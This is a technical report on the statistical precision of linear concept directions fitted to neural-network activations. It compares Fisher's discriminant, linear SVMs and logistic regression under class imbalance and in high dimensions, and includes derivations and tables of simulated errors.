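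Setting the j-th entry of l to 1 and the others to 0 gives the j-th coefficient. The mean of ν/ξ is ν/(m − 1), the stretch factor again, and the variance of the whole expression reproduces the covariance formula. Simulation also needs less computation with this representation, because a program can simulate a coefficient by drawing three numbers instead of drawing n activations and inverting a matrix.

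The same theory yields an exact test of whether lᵀβ is zero. Bodnar and colleagues take the distribution of the test statistic from Bodnar and Okhrin (2011), in *On the Product of Inverse Wishart and Normal Distributions*. Rearranged, the statistic is

T = √(n − p − 1) · lᵀβ̂ / √[ lᵀS⁻¹l · (νc + dᵀS⁻¹d) − (lᵀβ̂)² ].

If lᵀβ = 0, T has a t distribution with n − p − 1 degrees of freedom, whatever the values of Σ and the other coefficients. In one dimension, T reduces to the ordinary two-sample t statistic.

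Bodnar and colleagues use the test to ask whether two coefficients are equal, setting l to 1 in the position of one and −1 in the position of the other. The test also works for a single coefficient or any other fixed l. An analyst could take l to be the direction of a second concept and test whether the Fisher target for the first is perpendicular to it. The t distribution holds only for an l chosen in advance, so l must not come from the same examples.

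In high dimensions the test has little power against small effects. Suppose the concept in the example affects all 100 coordinates equally, so that each coefficient of β is 0.2. With 100 examples per set, an estimated coefficient has mean 0.41 and standard deviation 0.59, and a two-sided test at the 5% level detects it only about 10% of the time. With 1,000 per set, the test detects it about 87% of the time. Ranking coordinates by their estimated coefficients is therefore unreliable in the smaller sample, even though they all matter. If no coordinate mattered, testing all 100 would still produce five false discoveries on average.

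### From moments to better estimators

Much of the early theory concerned the discriminant score of a new example, because the score determines the error rate. Umunoza Gasana and colleagues credit Schaafsma (1982) and Davis (1987) with its exact mean and variance. For the usual rule, which classifies an activation by its side of the midpoint between the two sample means, the average score of a new concept example is

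½ · ν/(ν − p − 1) · [Δ² + p(1/n₀ − 1/n₁)].

The stretch factor appears here too, along with a bias that depends on the set sizes. With 50 concept examples, 950 references, p = 100 and Δ = 2, concept examples score 1.17 on average and references −3.28. A threshold of zero is much too close to the concept examples' average and misclassifies many of them. Because the error is in the offset, moving the threshold corrects it without changing the direction.

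Das Gupta (1968) studied the coefficients themselves in *Some aspects of discrimination function coefficients*. Haff (1979), in *An identity for the Wishart distribution with applications*, gave a general method for computing averages that involve a Wishart matrix, including successively higher moments. He later applied the theory to the coefficients in *On linear log-odds and estimation of discriminant coefficients* (1986), treating them as the gradient of the log-odds and asking which estimator has the smallest average squared error.

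The estimator (ν − p − 1)W⁻¹d removes the stretch and is unbiased. Haff proved that replacing the constant ν − p − 1 with any smaller number down to ν − p − 5 lowers the average squared error, provided the number stays positive. In the example with 100 examples per set, the unbiased estimator has an average squared error of 8.3, while a vector of zeros would have an error of 4. A smaller constant shortens the vector without changing its direction, so it does not help when only the direction is needed.

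Other estimators in the same literature do change the direction. Haff also considered adding a multiple of the identity to W before inverting it. Dey and Srinivasan (1991), in *On estimation of discriminant coefficients*, shortened W⁻¹d and added a small multiple of d. Both changes move the result towards the difference of means. Sheena and Gupta tested these estimators in simulations with three dimensions and ν = 50. Shortening alone reduced the average squared error by 4 to 9%, Haff's other estimator by 4 to 6%, and Dey and Srinivasan's by 4 to 13%. Since shortening alone achieves much of the reduction, these figures are weak evidence that the directions improved.

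## Linear support vector machines and logistic regression

The weights of a linear SVM or logistic regression have no explicit formula, so a program finds them by minimising a loss numerically. No exact expression is known for their mean or covariance. Large-sample theory approximates both, assuming that the number of dimensions stays fixed while the number of examples grows.

### The sandwich covariance

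Concept examples have the label y = 1 and references have y = −1. An activation x has the score f(x) = b + wᵀx. Linear SVMs and logistic regression both choose b and w to minimise an average loss over the examples, plus any penalty on w. The SVM uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf(x)), and logistic regression uses log(1 + exp(−yf(x))).

Write θ for b and w stacked into one vector, x̃ for x with a 1 in front, and θ* for the minimiser of the expected loss. At the estimate θ̂, the gradient of the average loss is zero. Expanding that gradient around θ* gives

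0 ≈ g + H(θ̂ − θ*), so θ̂ − θ* ≈ −H⁻¹g,

where g is the average gradient at θ* and H is the curvature of the expected loss. Since g averages n independent terms with mean zero, its covariance is G/n, where G is the covariance of one term. Therefore

Cov(θ̂) ≈ H⁻¹GH⁻¹/n.

Statisticians call this a sandwich covariance. Lee and Wang, in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, state the theorem for any convex loss that has a unique minimiser, a gradient at almost every example and a positive definite H. Under these conditions, the estimate is approximately normal in large samples.

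The sample median, for example, minimises the average of |x − m|, whose gradient is always 1 or −1, so G = 1. The curvature is 2f, where f is the density of the data at the median, so the variance is 1/(4nf²). The estimate is noisy if few observations lie near the median, because the loss is almost flat there, and the SVM has the same weakness.

### Only examples inside the margin move the SVM

An example lies inside the SVM's margin if yf(x) ≤ 1, which means that it is on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. There the gradient of the hinge loss is −yx̃, and everywhere else it is zero. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *A Bahadur Representation of the Linear Support Vector Machine*, used this to show that

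θ̂ − θ* ≈ H⁻¹ · (1/n) Σ yᵢx̃ᵢ,

where the sum runs only over the examples inside the margin of the target hyperplane. (Their theorem prints a minus sign in front, but their proof gives a plus.) The formula takes its name from Bahadur's similar result for sample quantiles. Each concept example inside the margin shifts the estimate one way and each reference inside it shifts the estimate the other way. Moving a clearly striped photograph even further from the boundary has no effect on the SVM, although it would change the difference of means.

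The two parts of the sandwich follow directly. G is the average of x̃x̃ᵀ over all examples, counting those outside the margin as zero. H depends only on the examples exactly at the margin's edge. If class k makes up a share πₖ of the examples, and yf(x) has density hₖ at the value 1 within that class, then

H = Σₖ πₖhₖ E[x̃x̃ᵀ | class k, yf(x) = 1].

Koo and colleagues need four conditions:

- Both classes have continuous densities with finite second moments.
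- The classes overlap: both densities are positive somewhere in common.
- The class means differ in at least one coordinate, by enough to outweigh any difference in class size.
- Both densities are positive on part of the margin's edge.

The penalty on w, relative to the average loss, must also shrink faster than 1/√n. A fixed C meets this requirement because C multiplies the sum of the losses, not their average. The original CAV software instead applies a constant penalty to the average loss, so the penalty remains in the limit, where it adds to H and changes the target. The theory also excludes samples that a hyperplane can separate without error, which are common when there are more dimensions than examples.

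Koo and colleagues tested the approximation on simulated normal data. In two dimensions it worked well. The average coefficient fell from 0.77 with 100 examples to 0.73 with 500, close to the target of 0.72. They then used the theoretical variance to test whether individual coefficients were zero, at the 5% level. With 6 dimensions and 250 examples, the test wrongly flagged a typical irrelevant coordinate in 6% of samples. With 24 dimensions, it did so in 70% of samples at n = 250, 29% at n = 500 and 7.5% at n = 2,000. Ten examples per dimension were far too few for the formula, which greatly underestimated the variance. Part of the excess variance may come from a lengthening of the coefficient vector, as happens with the Fisher direction, and this would not change the vector's direction.

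### Where the SVM points

For two normal classes with a common covariance, the SVM's target is parallel to Fisher's β. Suppose the classes are equally large. At the target the expected gradient is zero, so the concept and reference examples inside the margin must balance, both in number and in their sum. Let s = √(wᵀΣw) be the standard deviation of the scores within a class, and let m = Φ(a) be the share of each class that lies inside the margin, where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. Cutting a normal distribution off along w shifts its mean along Σw, so the balance of the sums is

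mμ₁ − φ(a)Σw/s = mμ₀ + φ(a)Σw/s.

Rearranging gives Σw = (ms/2φ(a))δ, so w is a multiple of Σ⁻¹δ. Setting wᵀΣw = s² then gives φ(a)/Φ(a) = Δ/2, which determines the margin. Koo and colleagues obtain this result for equal classes, and Lee and Wang extend it to unequal ones.

Chang, Park and Yan (2026), in *Using SVM to Estimate and Predict Binary Choice Models*, show that normality is not essential. They assume that the label depends on x only through a single score v = β₀ᵀx plus a constant, with random noise, and that the mean of x given v is linear in v. The second condition holds for elliptical distributions and for two normal classes with a common covariance. Under these assumptions, the SVM's target is a positive multiple of β₀, provided the classes are not too unequal in size. Logistic regression is consistent under the same assumptions, however unequal the classes are.

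If the smaller class has m examples, the limit for the SVM depends on the m examples from the larger class that most resemble the smaller class along β₀. When their average score reaches the smaller class's average, the best w is zero and the SVM assigns everything to the larger class.

For two normal classes, this happens when the ratio of concept examples to references falls below Φ(a), where a now solves φ(a)/Φ(a) = Δ. The limit for the SVM is about 2.6 references per concept example at Δ = 1, 17 at Δ = 2 and 280 at Δ = 3. With 50 concept examples and 950 references, or 19 references per concept example, the SVM's target at Δ = 2 is the zero vector.

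Chang and colleagues simulated estimates on either side of the limit, using two covariates with equal true weights, so the ratio of the estimated weights should be 1. In their design, the SVM fails once the larger class contains more than about 85% of the examples. The table gives the root mean square error of the ratio with 5,000 examples.

| Share of the larger class | SVM | SVM with class weights |
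|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 76% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 86% | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| 92% | 11.5 | 0.08 |
| 98% | 27.3 | 0.15 |

Class weights increase the loss for each example in the smaller class, or reduce it for each example in the larger class, so that both classes have the same total weight. Chang and colleagues prove that this removes the limit on the imbalance. An analyst who adds references to stabilise an SVM direction should therefore use class weights, because without them the extra references can destroy the direction.

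### Efficiency compared with Fisher's method

Under the normal model with a common covariance, the log-odds have slope β, so the target of logistic regression is β, including its length. All three methods therefore have the same target direction and can be compared by how noisy their estimates of it are.

For classes of equal size, the covariance of each estimate is kΣ⁻¹ plus a multiple of ββᵀ, once the SVM's vector is rescaled so that its target is β. The ββᵀ term affects only the vector's length, so k measures how unstable the direction is. For the Fisher direction, the large-sample formula in the previous section gives k = (4 + Δ²)/n. For logistic regression, H and G are equal and k = 1/(n·E[q(1 − q)]), where q is the probability that the model assigns to the concept. Examples that the model classifies with near certainty have q(1 − q) close to zero, so they add almost nothing to this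 expectation.

For the SVM, substituting the normal distribution into H and G gives

k = 4/(nm).

If Σ were known, the estimate Σ⁻¹d would have k = 4/n. The SVM is therefore as noisy as this estimate would be if it used only the nm examples inside the margin.

In 1975, Bradley Efron compared logistic regression with Fisher's method by their expected excess error rates, and Lee and Wang extended the comparison to the SVM. For equal classes, the ratio of excess errors equals the ratio of the k's. The table gives the results, calculated from the formulas above. An efficiency of 0.54 means that Fisher's method would reach the same precision with 54% of the examples.

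| Δ | Best possible accuracy | Examples inside the SVM margin | Efficiency of logistic regression | Efficiency of the SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 70% | 0.995 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 84% | 38% | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 93% | 17% | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 98% | 6% | 0.34 | 0.29 |

Both methods lose efficiency as the classes move apart, because fewer examples lie near the boundary. Nicolson and colleagues report 80 to 95% accuracy for concept classifiers. If that were the best possible accuracy for two equal normal classes, Δ would lie between 1.7 and 3.3, and the SVM's efficiency would fall from 0.81 to 0.47 over that range. Part of the SVM's inefficiency comes from the kink in the hinge loss. Lee and Wang find that an SVM with a squared hinge loss, which has no kink, is more efficient than logistic regression under the same model.

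The advantage of Fisher's discriminant depends on the normal model, which lets it use examples far from the boundary. Whether logistic regression or the SVM is more precise can also depend on the distribution. Chang and colleagues ran a second simulation in which one covariate was a mixture of two normal distributions. With 2,000 examples, logistic regression was slightly more precise when the mixture reduced to a single normal distribution (an error of 0.034, against 0.038 for the SVM). When the two components were far apart, the SVM's error was less than half that of logistic regression (0.016 against 0.036).

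### Logistic regression with unlimited references

In *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, Owen (2007) analyzed unpenalized logistic regression when the concept set stays fixed and the number of references n₀ grows without limit.

When the gradient is zero, the sum of (1 − q)x̃ over the concept examples equals the sum of qx̃ over the references. As references accumulate, the intercept b falls roughly like −log n₀ and every q becomes tiny. Then 1 − q is close to 1 for the concept examples and q is close to exp(b + wᵀx) for the references. Dividing the equation for x by the equation for the constant gives

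x̄₁ = E₀[x exp(wᵀx)] / E₀[exp(wᵀx)],

where E₀ is the average over the reference population. In other words, weight each reference by exp(wᵀx), and choose w so that the weighted average of the references equals the average of the concept examples. Statisticians call this reweighting an exponential tilt.

The fitted direction depends on the concept examples only through their average. Owen checked this on data for 29,812 chemical compounds, 608 of them active, by replacing all the active compounds with a single point at their average. The six coefficients changed by much less than their standard errors. *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance* (2021) extends the result to a class of loss functions that all have the same limit as logistic regression.

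If the references are normal with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ, the tilt moves their mean to μ₀ + Σw and leaves their covariance unchanged. Matching this mean to x̄₁ gives

w = Σ⁻¹(x̄₁ − μ₀).

This is a Fisher direction in which the covariance comes from the references alone. The concept examples need not be normal or have the same covariance. The convergence can be fast. With standard normal references and one concept example at x = 1, where the limiting slope is 1, Owen found slopes of 1.57 with 10 references, 1.07 with 100 and 1.01 with 1,000.

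The result requires the reference distribution to have light tails. With references from a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, the slope went to zero. The references must also surround x̄₁, meaning that in every direction a fixed share of them lies some distance beyond it. When Owen drew references from the interval between 0 and 1 and put the concept average at 1.25, reweighting the references could not move their mean that far, and the slope kept growing.

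Wenkmann and Garreau's main theorem adds the sampling noise and a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² on the total loss. Wenkmann and Garreau make four assumptions:

- The references surround x̄₁.
- n₀ exp(b) converges to a finite constant, with the activations measured from x̄₁.
- The estimated w converges to a fixed vector w*.
- E₀[‖x‖² exp(2vᵀx)] is finite for every vector v. Bounded activations satisfy this, as do normal ones.

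Under these assumptions, √n₀(ŵ − w*) converges to a normal distribution with mean zero and a sandwich covariance. Let r(x) be the tilt weight exp(w*ᵀx), scaled to average 1 over the references, and let x̄ᵣ be the weighted average of the references. After cancelling a common factor, their formula is H⁻¹VH⁻¹ with

H = E₀[r(x)(x − x̄ᵣ)(x − x̄ᵣ)ᵀ] + (λ/n₁)I and V = E₀[r(x)²(x − x̄ᵣ)(x − x̄ᵣ)ᵀ].

The variance of the direction therefore falls like 1/n₀, as it does for the difference of means. The third assumption presupposes that the estimate converges, and the first is hard to verify. Wenkmann and Garreau illustrate the first assumption by projecting activations onto two principal components, but references that surround a point in a two-dimensional projection may not surround it in the full space.

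The penalty does not fade as references accumulate, because the total weight of the concept examples stays at n₁. With normal references the target becomes

w* = (Σ + (λ/n₁)I)⁻¹(x̄₁ − μ₀),

which lies between the Fisher direction and the difference of means. Only more concept examples or a smaller λ move it towards the Fisher direction.

### How noisy the limit is

Suppose the references are normal and there is no penalty, and write β for Σ⁻¹(x̄₁ − μ₀) and Δ for the Mahalanobis distance from μ₀ to x̄₁. H is then simply Σ. For V, the average of r(x)² is exp(Δ²), and weighting the references by r(x)² moves their mean to μ₀ + 2Σβ, which is Σβ beyond x̄ᵣ. Hence V = exp(Δ²)(Σ + ΣββᵀΣ), and

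Cov(ŵ) ≈ (1/n₀) e^{Δ²} (Σ⁻¹ + ββᵀ).

The Fisher direction with the same fixed concept set, and a covariance estimated from the references, has

Cov(β̂) ≈ (1/n₀) [(1 + Δ²)Σ⁻¹ + ββᵀ].

The variance across β is therefore e^{Δ²}/(1 + Δ²) times as large for logistic regression. This ratio is about 1.4 at Δ = 1, 11 at Δ = 2 and 810 at Δ = 3. The multivariate formula and this comparison are this report's own calculations. Goldman and Zhang (2022) had already derived the one-dimensional formula, including its exponential growth, in *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*.

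The exponential appears because the tilt gives most of the weight to the few references that lie near the concept examples. The effective number of references is about n₀e^{−Δ²}, so at Δ = 2 a thousand references provide about as much information as 18 equally weighted ones. Goldman and Zhang's simulations, with a single concept example and up to 5,000 standard normal references, agree with the formula when the example lies one standard deviation from the reference mean, but convergence is much slower at two.

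That slow convergence matters, because the limiting formula greatly overstates the noise at realistic set sizes. When the references are not overwhelmingly numerous, q cannot exceed 1, which caps the influence of the references nearest the concept. Keeping q exact in the sandwich formula, and assuming many examples per dimension, gives these ratios of logistic regression's variance to Fisher's across β:

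| References per concept example | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 5.8 | 16 |
| No limit | 1.4 | 11 | 810 |

With ten references per concept example, Fisher's method and logistic regression are about equally sensitive to the choice of references. Each further reference reduces this sensitivity more for Fisher's method, so the gap widens with more references. The sensitivity of logistic regression also falls, but more slowly than 1/n₀ until it reaches the limiting regime.

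A penalty reduces the Δ² in the exponent to w*ᵀΣw*. With 50 concept examples, λ = 1 and a variance of 0.01 in every coordinate, w* is a third as long as β, so at Δ = 3 the exponent falls from 9 to 1. Sampling error in the concept average increases Δ², because Δ is the distance to x̄₁ and not to the concept population's mean. If the concept set has covariance Σ, the increase averages p/n₁, which is 2 with 100 dimensions and 50 concept examples.

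### The hinge loss with unlimited references

Wenkmann and Garreau state a similar theorem for the hinge loss. The theorem gives a normal limit around a fixed vector w*, with a variance that again falls like 1/n₀. But the loss they analyse is an average over all n₁ + n₀ examples, so the concept examples have a total weight of n₁/(n₁ + n₀), which tends to zero. The limiting loss is

E₀[max(0, 1 + b + wᵀx)] + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

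and it does not involve the concept at all. Setting w = 0 and b to −1 or less makes both terms zero, which is the smallest value they can take. Any other w makes the second term positive, so w* must be the zero vector.

The stated limit therefore cannot hold in this case. The theorem assumes that w*ᵀx has a continuous density near −1, but if w* is zero then w*ᵀx is always zero. The proof also omits the intercept when it differentiates the loss. If b were fixed at zero, the target could be nonzero, but it would depend only on the references, so the same vector would represent stripes, dots and every other concept.

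The estimate becomes exactly zero, rather than only approaching it, when in every direction u the n₁ references furthest along u have an average at least as far along u as x̄₁. This is because a small step along u from w = 0 and b = −1, with b adjusted freely, raises the total loss of those n₁ references by at least as much as it lowers the total loss of the concept examples. If the references surround x̄₁, as logistic regression requires, the estimate reaches zero as soon as there are enough of them. Chang and colleagues describe the same failure for severe imbalance.

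In Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, hinge-loss directions did become more stable as references were added. But the experiments used at most 300 references, mostly in layers with far more than 300 dimensions, where so few points cannot surround any other point. The results are therefore compatible with the failure of the theorem and do not support its limit.

Class weights that give each class half of the total weight fix this problem. The concept examples then keep their influence however many references there are, and the limiting loss has a nonzero minimiser whenever x̄₁ differs from μ₀. The density assumption can then hold, and the sandwich argument gives a variance that falls like 1/n₀.

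For two normal classes with a common covariance, a fading penalty and many examples per dimension, the weighted SVM has

k = (1/m)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀),

where m is again the share of each class inside the margin. The Fisher direction, when references are plentiful, has k = 1/n₁ + (1 + Δ²)/n₀. At Δ = 2, with 50 concept examples and 5,000 references, the references contribute 0.0005 to the SVM's k and 0.001 to Fisher's, while the concept examples contribute 0.052 and 0.02. An analyst who redrew only the references would conclude that the weighted SVM is about twice as stable as the Fisher direction, although its variance over redraws of both sets is two and a half times as large.

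## When the number of dimensions rivals the number of examples

The large-sample formulas for the Fisher direction, the SVM and logistic regression assume that p stays fixed while n grows. A concept probe trained on 64 examples in a layer of 2,048 dimensions is far from that limit. Statisticians therefore use a different limit, in which p and n grow together and the aspect ratio γ = p/n stays fixed. The error in the direction does not vanish in this limit, and simple formulas give its size.

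### What the means and the covariance each cost

Take two normal classes with a common covariance Σ and equally large sets. For the Fisher direction, the convenient measure of agreement is the cosine in the metric of Σ, β̂ᵀΣβ / √(β̂ᵀΣβ̂ · βᵀΣβ). This is the within-class correlation between the scores of the estimate and those of its target. Its square converges to

(1 − γ) · Δ²/(Δ² + 4γ), for γ below 1.

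*On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis* (Wang and Jiang, 2018) derives this limit as an error rate. A direction with cosine ρ in this metric separates the classes by ρΔ standard deviations, so with the best threshold it misclassifies a fraction Φ(−ρΔ/2) of new examples. The high-dimensional error rate that Bodnar and colleagues derive for equal sets contains the same expression.

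Wang and Jiang find the two factors by removing one source of error at a time. If Σ is known and only the means are estimated, the squared cosine is Δ²/(Δ² + 4γ). The 4γ is the total error variance of the difference of means, since each of its p coordinates has an error variance of 4/n in units of within-class spread, and 4p/n = 4γ. If the means are known and only Σ is estimated, the squared cosine is 1 − γ. When both are estimated, the squared cosine is the product of these two factors.

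When Σ = I, the difference of means has the same target as the Fisher direction but doesn't use S, so its squared cosine with that target is Δ²/(Δ² + 4γ) for any γ. At Δ = 2 and γ = 0.5, the squared cosine is 0.67 for the difference of means and 0.33 for the Fisher direction. Both values agree with the exact results for 100 dimensions and 100 examples per set.

The factor 1 − γ comes from the eigenvalues of S. When Σ = I, the eigenvalues of Σ all equal 1, but those of S spread out between (1 − √γ)² and (1 + √γ)², by a theorem of Marchenko and Pastur. At γ = 0.5 they range from 0.09 to 2.9, and at γ = 0.9 from 0.0026 to 3.8. Inverting S turns an eigenvalue of 0.0026 into a weight of about 380, so S⁻¹d points mostly along the few directions in which the sample varied least. The inverse eigenvalues average 1/(1 − γ) and their squares average 1/(1 − γ)³. The squared cosine between S⁻¹d and d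 is the square of the first average divided by the second, which is 1 − γ.

The same two powers appear in the coefficients. The stretch factor of the Fisher direction tends to 1/(1 − γ), and Bodnar and colleagues show that the variance of a fixed combination of coefficients grows like 1/(1 − γ)³. They compared this limit with the exact distribution for γ up to 0.95 and found fairly small discrepancies, which were larger at γ = 0.8 and 0.95.

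As before, moving the classes farther apart does not remove the loss from estimating Σ. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (Dobriban and Wager, 2015) shows for a more general family of estimators that the angle between the estimated direction and the target does not go to zero as the separation grows.

This loss may not show up in accuracy. If an analyst has 200 examples and each coordinate adds 0.04 to Δ², the squared cosine between the Fisher direction and the target is 0.67(1 − γ), which falls steadily as the number of coordinates grows. Accuracy depends on γ(1 − γ), which peaks at γ = 0.5, or 100 coordinates. The Fisher direction therefore classifies 64% of new examples correctly with either 20 or 180 coordinates, but its cosine to the target is 0.77 with 20 and 0.26 with 180.

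For sets of unequal size, 4γ becomes p/n₁ + p/n₀. Extra references improve the Fisher direction more than the difference of means, because they also make S more accurate. With 1,000 dimensions, 50 concept examples, Δ = 4 and Σ = I, going from 1,200 to 20,000 references raises the cosine of the Fisher direction from 0.29 to 0.65, but that of the difference of means only from 0.66 to 0.67. This assumes that the references have the same covariance as the concept examples.

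### Repairs for a singular covariance

Once p exceeds n − 2, S has no inverse, because the within-class deviations span only n − 2 dimensions and the estimated variance is zero in every direction perpendicular to them. An analyst who still wants to correct for the covariance has three common options.

The pseudo-inverse inverts the nonzero eigenvalues of S and leaves the zeros as they are, so it discards the part of d that lies outside the span of the deviations. When Σ = I, the span holds only about 1/γ of the squared length of d, and inverting unequal eigenvalues rotates the part that remains. Together these effects multiply the squared cosine by (1/γ)(1 − 1/γ), which is at most a quarter. As Wang and Jiang recount, Bickel and Levina proved in 2004 that Fisher's rule approaches random guessing as p/n goes to infinity.

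Ridge regularization replaces S with S + λI, which has an inverse for any positive λ. For Σ = I, Wang and Jiang give the limit of the squared cosine as Δ²/(Δ² + 4γ) times 2a/(a + b), where b = 1 + γ + λ and a = √(b² − 4γ). The table compares the factor 2a/(a + b) with the corresponding factor for the pseudo-inverse. For the difference of means, this factor is always 1.

| γ | Pseudo-inverse | Ridge, λ close to 0 | Ridge, λ = 1 |
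|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The first two columns agree up to γ = 1 and differ above it. Ridge with a tiny λ gives very large weight to the directions in which S has no variance, while the pseudo-inverse discards them. At γ = 32 nearly all of d lies in those directions, so the pseudo-inverse discards most of what ridge keeps.

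The drawback of ridge is that it estimates a different direction. With unlimited data it returns (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, which lies between β and δ. In the earlier example with δ = (1, 1) and variances 1 and 9, β is 6 degrees from the first axis. The ridge direction is at 11 degrees for λ = 1 and 30 degrees for λ = 10, and it approaches δ, at 45 degrees, as λ grows.

In high dimensions, the average ridge direction is further from β than λ alone suggests, because the noise in S acts as an additional penalty. In Wang and Jiang's limit, the average points along (Σ + κI)⁻¹δ, where κ solves

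κ · [1 − (1/n) Σⱼ sⱼ/(sⱼ + κ)] = λ

and the sⱼ are the eigenvalues of Σ. When p exceeds n, κ stays positive even as λ goes to zero. The method then corrects for the covariance only in directions with variance comparable to κ or larger.

A third repair, which gives the naive Bayes classifier, keeps only the diagonal of S and divides each coordinate of d by its own variance. It is far more stable because it estimates only p variances instead of the p(p + 1)/2 distinct entries of the full covariance. Wang and Jiang point out that when Σ is a multiple of the identity, naive Bayes avoids the 1 − γ loss and always beats Fisher's rule.

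The diagonal method ignores correlations, which can lower accuracy considerably. Suppose two coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and the class means differ by 1 in the first coordinate only. Fisher's β is proportional to (1, −0.9), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels most of the noise in the first. It classifies 87% of examples correctly. The diagonal target is (1, 0), which is 42 degrees away and classifies 69% correctly. If the largest eigenvalue of Σ is r times the smallest, then by Kantorovich's inequality the squared cosine between δ and β in the metric of Σ is at least 4r/(1 + r)². Here r is 19 and the squared cosine equals the bound of 0.19, so this example is the worst possible case for these eigenvalues.

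However, that ratio does not determine how well ridge works. Dobriban and Wager compared two covariance matrices with similar ratios, and set the class means so that the best possible error was 1% in both cases. The eigenvalues of one followed an exponential distribution, and the other matrix came from a model of related populations in genetics. Regularized discriminant analysis had a much higher error on the first. Their formula, which uses all the eigenvalues, predicted the error in both cases.

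### When a hyperplane separates the samples

Although the SVM and logistic regression don't invert a covariance matrix, they have trouble in high dimensions because some hyperplane perfectly separates the concept examples from the references, whether or not the concept exists.

In the 1960s, Thomas Cover counted how often this happens. Of the 2ⁿ ways to label n points in general position, a hyperplane through the origin can separate

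2 · [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, p−1)],

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. Dividing by 2ⁿ gives the probability that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most p − 1 heads. This is one half when p = n/2, and for large n it jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 around that point. With 64 randomly labelled examples, the probability is 0.1% in 20 dimensions, 50% in 32 and 99.9% in 44. An intercept counts as one more dimension. Perfect accuracy on the training examples is therefore no evidence for a concept in a layer with thousands of dimensions, since two sets of random photographs would give the same result.

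Real differences between the classes make separation easier. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, found the exact threshold for logistic regression with normal covariates. When the classes are balanced, the samples become separable once p/n exceeds

h = min over t of E[(tV − Z)₊²],

where (x)₊ is the larger of x and 0, and Z is standard normal. V is the standardised coordinate along the true direction, with its sign flipped for references. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the best t is 0 and h = 1/2, which is Cover's result.

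The geometric argument carries over to two equal normal classes, for which V is normal with mean Δ/2 and variance 1. Minimising numerically gives these thresholds:

| Δ | Best possible accuracy | Samples separable above p/n of about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.27 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.05 |

At Δ = 3, 100 examples are usually separable in 20 dimensions, even though no hyperplane can classify more than 93% of the population correctly.

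Class imbalance also lowers the threshold. When 90% of the labels belong to one class and are unrelated to the covariates, Candès and Sur's formula gives a threshold of 0.255. In their simulations with 4,000 examples, the samples always overlapped below 0.24 and were always separable above 0.28. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the threshold to other models for binary labels and to elliptical distributions.

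When the samples are separable, unpenalized logistic regression has no finite solution, because lengthening a separating vector makes every label more probable and so keeps raising the likelihood. The direction of the vector still converges. For a long vector w, the loss of an example is close to exp(−yf(x)), so the examples nearest the boundary contribute almost all of the total loss, and reducing it further means moving the boundary away from them. Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020) recount in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* that gradient descent on the unpenalized logistic loss converges in direction to the hard-margin SVM, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples.

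### Which formulas fail

The sandwich covariance assumes that the estimate is close to a finite target, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n. On separable samples, unpenalized logistic regression has no finite estimate, and a hard-margin SVM has no examples on the wrong side of its margin, so the formulas for both methods fail, as do the efficiencies derived from them. The theorem on logistic regression with unlimited references also fails if there are fewer references than dimensions, because so few points cannot surround the concept average.

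The formulas are unreliable even before the samples become separable, as Koo and colleagues showed in SVM simulations at a γ of only about 0.1. For logistic regression with normal covariates, Sur and Candès derived corrections in 2019 that depend on p/n and the signal strength. But *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) notes that these corrections come from a system of equations that has no unique solution on the separable side of the threshold.

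The exact covariance formula for the Fisher direction requires more examples than dimensions, as does the ridge theory that Schnoor and colleagues apply to concept vectors. The formulas for the difference of means hold without this requirement.

### When every example is a support vector

In very high dimensions, the hard-margin SVM becomes simple again. Its weight vector is a weighted sum of the support vectors, the examples that lie exactly on the margin. In low dimensions, few examples are support vectors. Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, give conditions under which every example is one. The weight vector is then the shortest one that interpolates the labels, giving each concept example a score of exactly +1 and each reference a score of exactly −1.

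Hsu and colleagues prove that, for an SVM without an intercept, every example is a support vector exactly when each coefficient βᵢ has the same sign as its label yᵢ. The coefficients are β = K⁻¹y, where K is the n by n matrix of inner products between the examples, and the shortest interpolating vector is the sum of βᵢxᵢ.

A rough calculation shows when this happens. If Σ = I and the labels are unrelated to the activations, any two activations are nearly perpendicular, so K is close to a multiple of the identity and each yᵢβᵢ is close to the same positive number. The yᵢβᵢ vary with a standard deviation of about √(n/p) times that number. The largest of n such deviations is about √(2 log n) standard deviations, so all the yᵢβᵢ remain positive if p is greater than 2n log n. Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional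 features*, prove that for normal activations the transition occurs at exactly this point, which is about 532 dimensions for 64 examples. They also saw the same transition in simulations with many other distributions.

If p is only a fixed multiple of n, some examples will lie outside the margin once n is large enough, though they may be few. According to a formula that Hsu and colleagues quote from the physicists Buhot and Gordon, about 99.5% of examples are support vectors when p is eight times n.

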